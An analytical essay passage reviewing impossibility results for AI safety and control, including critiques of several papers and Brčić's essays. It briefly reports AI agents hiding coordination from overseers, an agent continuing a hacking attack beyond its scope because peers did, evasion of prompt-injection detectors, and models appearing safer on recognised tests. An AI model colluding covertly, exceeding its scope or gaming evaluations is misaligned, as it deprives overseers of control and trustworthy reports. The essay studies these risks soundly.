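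Others have used the survey to argue for stronger claims than it makes. In an online forum post, a student of the systems theorist Forrest Landry quoted the survey's definition of control and argued that artificial general intelligence would inevitably cause human extinction, whatever goals it started with.

The argument is about machinery that maintains itself and makes its own replacement parts. To control the effects of these parts, the machinery has to measure its surroundings, predict what will happen, compare the result with its goals and make corrections. It can do this for only a small share of the effects. Some of the others will happen to help certain parts survive or multiply, and those parts will become more common, as in natural selection. Computer hardware also needs different conditions from human bodies, such as the extreme heat used in making chips. Over time, the argument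 goes, the machinery will change the planet to suit itself, making it uninhabitable for people. Landry estimates this would take less than 500 years.

The most persistent critic in the comments accepted that the pressure was real but not that it was irresistible. He suggested that designers could give an AI a strong aversion to pollution, and that a society of AIs could maintain a culture that enforced it. He mentioned India's sacred cows as an example of a more intelligent species restraining itself for a very long time. He thought it easy to imagine simple worlds in which a controller manages such pressures, so the defenders would have to show what makes our world different. He considered the scenario plausible and worth taking seriously, but thought that presenting it as a logical necessity weakened the case for it.

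Another commenter questioned whether control should be the goal. He wanted an AI whose values would lead to good outcomes after people had lost control, and he expected it to be better than people at keeping its successors aligned. This approach would give up control in Yampolskiy's sense but might still provide safety. The post's author replied that any alignment method needs a feedback loop to correct errors, so limits on control also limit alignment.

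The author's main defence was that selection acts on every effect, while a controller can track only a few. This is true, but a controller doesn't always have to track effects one by one. A cannery can't predict how each bacterium will mutate, but it can kill practically all of them by heating the tin. Similarly, machinery that checked every new part against a stored original could remove most of the variation that selection depends on. The author's best answer is that a learning system has to change to be useful, so it can't reject everything new. Whether it could learn freely in some respects while staying fixed in the ones that matter is an open question, which the survey's definition of control doesn't resolve.

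## Can impossibility results guide safety research?

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brčić and Yampolskiy treat impossibility theorems as constraints that rule out some plans for safe AI. Researchers can then search among the remaining plans without committing early to any one of them. For example, Rice's theorem rules out writing a program that correctly judges every AI before release. It still allows certifying only systems built in a restricted way, or releasing a system while keeping a way to correct it.

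They start from the limits because safety research that follows the technology will always be behind it. A method for checking this year's language models may be useless for their successors, but a theorem about all computer programs also covers programs not yet written. The drawback is that such a theorem uses no facts about the systems people build. Working inwards means adding those facts and checking each time whether the limit still applies.

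Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, offers an encouraging precedent. Its most famous open question is whether P equals NP, or roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. *No Go Theorems* (2013), a post on Lipton's blog, describes a barrier to answering it. If every program is given an oracle, a device that answers certain questions in one step, then P equals NP with some oracles but not with others. A proof that treats programs as black boxes would work equally well with any oracle, so it can't settle the question. Anyone who thinks they have a proof should check it for this flaw first.

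The barrier lets researchers avoid a dead end, though it hasn't produced an answer. It is also unusually easy to apply, because mathematicians agree on what a proof is. By contrast, a plan for safe AI is often a few paragraphs of prose, and it can be hard to tell whether a theorem applies to it.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) offers a clearer case within AI. It proposes machines that halt, built from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned. The undecidability result rules out checking arbitrary models for alignment and suggests this approach instead. Showing that a combination of safe operations is itself safe takes further work, because operations that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as when unlocking a door and switching off an alarm let a burglar in.

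### Correction, undo and debate

Among other directions, Brčić and Yampolskiy recommend keeping a human in the loop, so that the system stays open to information and correction from people while it runs. Since behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people want, it is risky to let a machine learn someone's goals once and then pursue them unattended. If the machine brings Ana water when she wanted tea, she should be able to correct it.

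This works less well if the machine also changes what Ana wants. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls this "performative target shift". Suppose a news assistant gradually makes its reader angrier, and the reader then asks for angrier news. The assistant responds to every correction, but it may end up providing news the reader would have rejected at the start.

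Without absolute guarantees, some mistakes may get through, so we should prefer mistakes that people can reverse. For example, an AI office assistant can move files to a bin for 30 days instead of erasing them. But somebody still has to notice the mistake within 30 days, and some mistakes, such as leaking a password, are irreversible.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The judge may not be able to find an error in a long calculation, but may recognise it once the opposing system points to the line. This reduces the disadvantage of a judge who knows less than the debaters, as long as the debaters don't collude. Collusion is a real concern, since Großmann cites work by Motwani and colleagues showing that agents can hide their coordination in their messages.

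Brčić and Yampolskiy also suggest giving a system several objectives instead of one. They rely partly on theorems in the style of Arrow's, which show that no single objective can have every property we would want. Suppose a team scores four designs from 0 to 10:

| Design | Safety | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 9 |
| D | 5 | 5 |

B is both safer and more beneficial than D, so the team can drop D without deciding how much safety matters compared with benefit. None of the remaining options beats another on both counts, so economists call them Pareto-optimal.

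A person has to choose among A, B and C. They could use a formula that gives safety a weight w and benefit a weight 1 − w. C then wins if w is below 0.5, B wins between 0.5 and about 0.57, and A wins above that. Raising w from 0.49 to 0.58 therefore changes the choice from the least safe of the three designs to the safest. The mathematics doesn't determine the weight or the scores. If D's true safety score were 7, for example, the team would have been wrong to drop it.

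### How much can an explanation hide?

The survey's theorem on the "unfairness of explainability" is the best test of the method because it leads to a question someone could investigate. A simplified explanation can fit several accounts of the same decision, as with the purchasing system's choice of supplier.

Suppose a bank's system has three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether she has a low income, has debts and lives in a certain neighbourhood. There are eight kinds of applicant, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for accepting and rejecting them. The system rejects an applicant and gives the explanation that it rejects everyone with a low income. If this is true, it settles four of the eight cases and leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The applicant can't tell which of these the bank uses. It might accept everybody else, or it might also reject everybody from the neighbourhood.

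Each additional case that a more detailed explanation settles halves the number of remaining rules, until the full table of eight cases leaves only one. But the full table is the whole rule, and with 20 facts instead of three it would have more than a million rows, too many for anyone to read.

Brčić and Yampolskiy therefore propose studying how large the gap is for a given complexity of explanation. Counting rules is probably a poor way to measure it, since many of the differences may be harmless. It would be more useful to know the worst thing the system could be doing while its explanation remains true. In the example, a bank prejudiced against the neighbourhood could still turn away two kinds of applicant whom the explanation doesn't mention. If one more sentence in the explanation committed the system to accepting everyone with a higher income and no debts, the bank could turn away only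 one kind.

With enough results of this kind, a regulator could decide how much detail to require for a loan and how much for a medical diagnosis. The theorem doesn't provide such results. Its proof sketches an argument that a gap exists, and measuring the gap would require a definition of harm and a realistic model of the system. Still, this is a better research question than "how do we make AI explain itself honestly?", which presupposes that a short explanation could be enough.

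### Copies and self-knowledge

The survey's other two new theorems, whose proofs are also only sketched, are harder to use. "Misaligned embodiment" concerns an agent that somebody copies by accident. Brčić and Yampolskiy argue that the copies can be misaligned with each other despite starting out identical.

Suppose two delivery robots run the same program, with the goal "keep my battery charged", and there is only one charger. "My battery" refers to a different battery for each robot, so they compete. With the goal "deliver the parcels", they would not have this conflict, though they might still disagree about the best route because they have seen different streets. The result therefore depends on what kind of goal the agent has. It gives designers a reason to check any goal that refers to the agent itself before they run many copies.

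Groups of agents can also cause trouble by disagreeing too little. Großmann recounts an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope but favoured continuing, partly because its peers were doing it.

"Limited self-awareness" is the claim that no agent can be completely aware of itself. A counting argument makes this plausible. If a machine has 1,000 bits of memory, a complete record of its current memory generally also needs 1,000 bits, which leaves no room for a program that uses the record. The machine would also change while making the record.

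The theorem is weaker than it sounds. A program can contain a complete copy of its own source code. A larger machine can store a full snapshot of a smaller one, so the limit doesn't apply to outside observers with enough memory. An agent also rarely needs to know everything about itself. A robot that knows its battery level and the position of its arm can work safely without tracking every bit in its memory. The theorem still counts against any plan in which an AI is the only judge of its own safety, but there were already good reasons to reject such plans.

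### Objections to using limits as a guide

Published criticism of the survey itself is scarce, and later papers tend to cite it in passing. The main objections concern the general approach.

One objection is that a theorem's assumptions may not fit real systems. Lipton warned of this, but in the passage Brčić quotes in *Impossibility theorems in AI*, Lipton also says that such proofs at least show where to attack a problem. The objection is therefore a reason to check the assumptions, which can be productive. According to Großmann, even simple properties of common neural networks are NP-complete to verify, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Großmann adds that such results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Verification remains possible in some cases. For example, Claude proved the security properties of 123 software libraries.

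Few engineers ask for perfection, and a theorem against perfect alignment is little help to someone who wants a system that is good enough. *Human-Compatible AI*, Noema's exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, includes the point that machines could resolve most moral dilemmas wrongly without catastrophe. Russell also says that differences in people's values are "far from impossible to handle".

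However, some influential proposals treat alignment as a task that can be completed. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longstanding critic of AI development, as wanting all development to stop until "the alignment problem has been solved". If "solved" means that a proof covers every future situation, the theorems suggest that the pause would never end. If it means that the risk is low enough, someone has to specify how low. The theorems are useful because they show the need to choose between these definitions, although they don't determine which to use.

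A list of limits also doesn't show which ones matter most, and the survey offers no good way to tell. Its table gives a theorem about shallow neural networks the same space as one about human preferences. To set priorities, researchers need evidence about which limits cause failures in practice. Großmann collects some of this evidence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that programs for detecting prompt injection, an attack that slips unwanted instructions to an AI agent, did little better than chance when attackers manipulated the context. Deckenbach and colleagues found that models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful requests more often on such tests, which suggests that test results can make models look safer than they are. Both findings support working on monitoring and testing first. There is no comparable evidence that incomplete self-awareness has caused an accident.

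On his page for the survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brčić says that knowing the limits helps people set realistic expectations and identify genuinely hard problems. This is a more modest claim than the one in the survey's abstract, which calls the approach the most prudent one for long-term safety. It is also easier to defend, because the abstract's claim would require a comparison with the alternatives.

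### Does undecidability favour a diverse crowd of AIs?

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) draw a much bolder practical conclusion from undecidability in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They argue that because nobody can force AI agents into perfect alignment, people should maintain a variety of agents with different goals that keep one another in check.

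The paper's *Supplementary Information* uses the halting problem to show that no algorithm can tell for every agent whether its output will ever settle down. This is correct, but the supplement then claims that steering an AI is impossible for the same reason, which doesn't follow. An engineer can build an agent whose output settles without having a method for judging every other agent. The conclusion would also undermine the paper's own proposal to mix agents, because the purpose of mixing them is to steer the group.

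They also state that the chance of all the agents becoming harmful falls exponentially with their number, if the agents are independent and have unrelated objectives. If each of ten agents has a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance that all ten are harmful is one in ten billion. But the agents may share a flaw if they learned from the same data. If there is a 2% chance that a shared flaw makes all of them harmful, adding agents cannot bring the risk below 2%. One harmful agent may also be enough to do the damage. The chance that at least one of ten independent agents is harmful is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and it rises with every agent added.

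Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues staged debates on ten ethical topics and analysed 1,029 comments. In one version, a human expert tried to unsettle models the researchers class as proprietary, including ChatGPT and Claude. In the other, two open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, tried to unsettle other open models. The proprietary models mostly kept their positions, while the open models changed their opinions more often and spread over more than 12 clusters of ideas.

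Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues take this variety as a sign of resilience. But both the models and the troublemakers differed between the two versions, so it is hard to say what caused the difference. More importantly, they measured opinions and tone, not whether varied groups prevent more harm. An agent that changes its mind when a subversive model pushes it may be easy to manipulate. In King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, Hector Zenil, the study's senior author, says that agents can influence one another without central control. The debates support that, but they don't show that this influence makes people safer.

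Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, reach a narrower conclusion and define its terms much more clearly. They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at the same time. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

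The proof concerns a system A that judges whether programs halt on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a special program G:

1. G receives a program P and a record that supposedly shows A examining P.
2. If the record is valid and ends with A certifying that P always halts, G runs P on this same input and returns a different output. Otherwise G stops immediately.
3. If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs only programs that A has correctly certified. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G halts.
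4. If A ever certified G, we could give G its own code and the record of that certification. G would then have to return an output different from its own output, which is impossible. So A never certifies G.

People who trust an accurate A can therefore solve a problem that A can't. Developers could teach a new version of A about G, but the same construction would produce another program on which the new version fails. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state.

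Limiting the running time doesn't remove the problem. For any time limit T, there is a program for which a short proof settles whether it halts within T steps, but an accurate, trusted system can't answer that question unless it runs for almost T steps itself. Letting the system state probabilities doesn't remove the problem either. If a system always halts and the probabilities it states are within 0.25 of the true ones, there is still a program that provably halts with at least 99% probability and on which the system always abstains.

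Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst cases and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their definition of human-level reasoning is also very demanding, since a system fails it by missing a single problem. For most uses, saying "don't know" about G seems a small sacrifice for accuracy. The theorem is a good example of what Brčić and Yampolskiy have in mind, because a developer can see which three properties conflict and decide which to relax. The practical advice from Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, by contrast, depends almost entirely on claims that the undecidability proof doesn't support.

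### Where Brčić took the subject in 2025

Brčić's 2025 essays are about who benefits when people hand decisions to machines. In *The Memory Wars*, he introduces "cognitive sovereignty", the ability of people, groups and nations to keep their thinking autonomous, and worries that companies or states could exploit what an assistant stores about its user. The two-part *The Power Gambit* begins with an app that Brčić had set to block distractions. It worked as instructed and blocked a call from his brother, who had just found their father dead.

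Brčić summarises the danger as risk = direction error × power level. Direction error is the angle between what a person intends and what the system does, from 0° to 180°. A walker 1° off course misses a target 100 metres away by under two metres, while an aircraft with the same error misses an airport 10,000 kilometres away by about 175 kilometres. His real-world example is the flight-control software on a Boeing aircraft, which relied on a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down when that sensor failed.

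This is a helpful rule of thumb. A small fault deserves more attention in a more powerful system. But it isn't a theorem, despite Brčić's talk of unforgiving mathematics. He gives no way to measure the angle between a person's values and a hiring decision, and a single angle can't represent several conflicting objectives. The two factors also aren't independent, since he says that a sufficiently powerful system may acquire a drive to survive and so change direction.

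In the second part of *The Power Gambit*, Brčić proposes a three-step audit called Seal, Re-aim, Tune. He illustrates it with Sarah, the head of a start-up who is choosing a hiring tool:

- **Seal** concerns memory. Sarah notices that the tool's recommendations will enter the company's records and slowly reshape its culture.
- **Re-aim** concerns goals. She wants people who thrive in ambiguity but hasn't defined this in measurable terms.
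- **Tune** concerns action. The tool learned from large corporations' data, and she can't pause it if she sees bias emerging.

She picks a different tool that has transparent training data and human oversight. Brčić reports 40% better hiring outcomes six months later but doesn't say how they were measured. The questions are still useful, and a small company could answer them in an afternoon.

The essays draw on the survey's themes but make little use of its theorems. The blocked call shows the difference between following an order and serving its purpose, and Brčić's worry about assistants that secretly serve somebody else resembles the problem of telling honest explanations from plausible ones. But he doesn't derive the formula or the audit from an impossibility result, and the reading list for the second part doesn't include the survey. He does connect the survey and the essays in *Strategy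 Engines for the Cognitive-Sovereignty Era*, an outline of his research programme, where he lists the survey alongside the essays as covering "the things alignment can never guarantee".

Brčić also proposes that, before delegating anything to a system, we imagine that it has total power over its domain and that we can no longer intervene, and then ask what it would do for us. This test is a thought experiment, so it is compatible with the constant human correction recommended in a survey he co-wrote. It can reveal that a system behaves well only because somebody is watching, which is a good reason to continue oversight.

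The question is hard to answer because nobody has seen the system with total power, so any answer depends on assumptions that its record so far can't confirm. If we demanded certainty, every highly capable system would fail the test, and so would most employees. A trainee surgeon may be unsafe alone but perfectly safe with a senior colleague in the room. The test is therefore better for deciding where supervision matters most than for deciding what to allow. Sarah's choice fits this reading, since she bought a tool that she could stop rather than looking for one that she could trust with total power.
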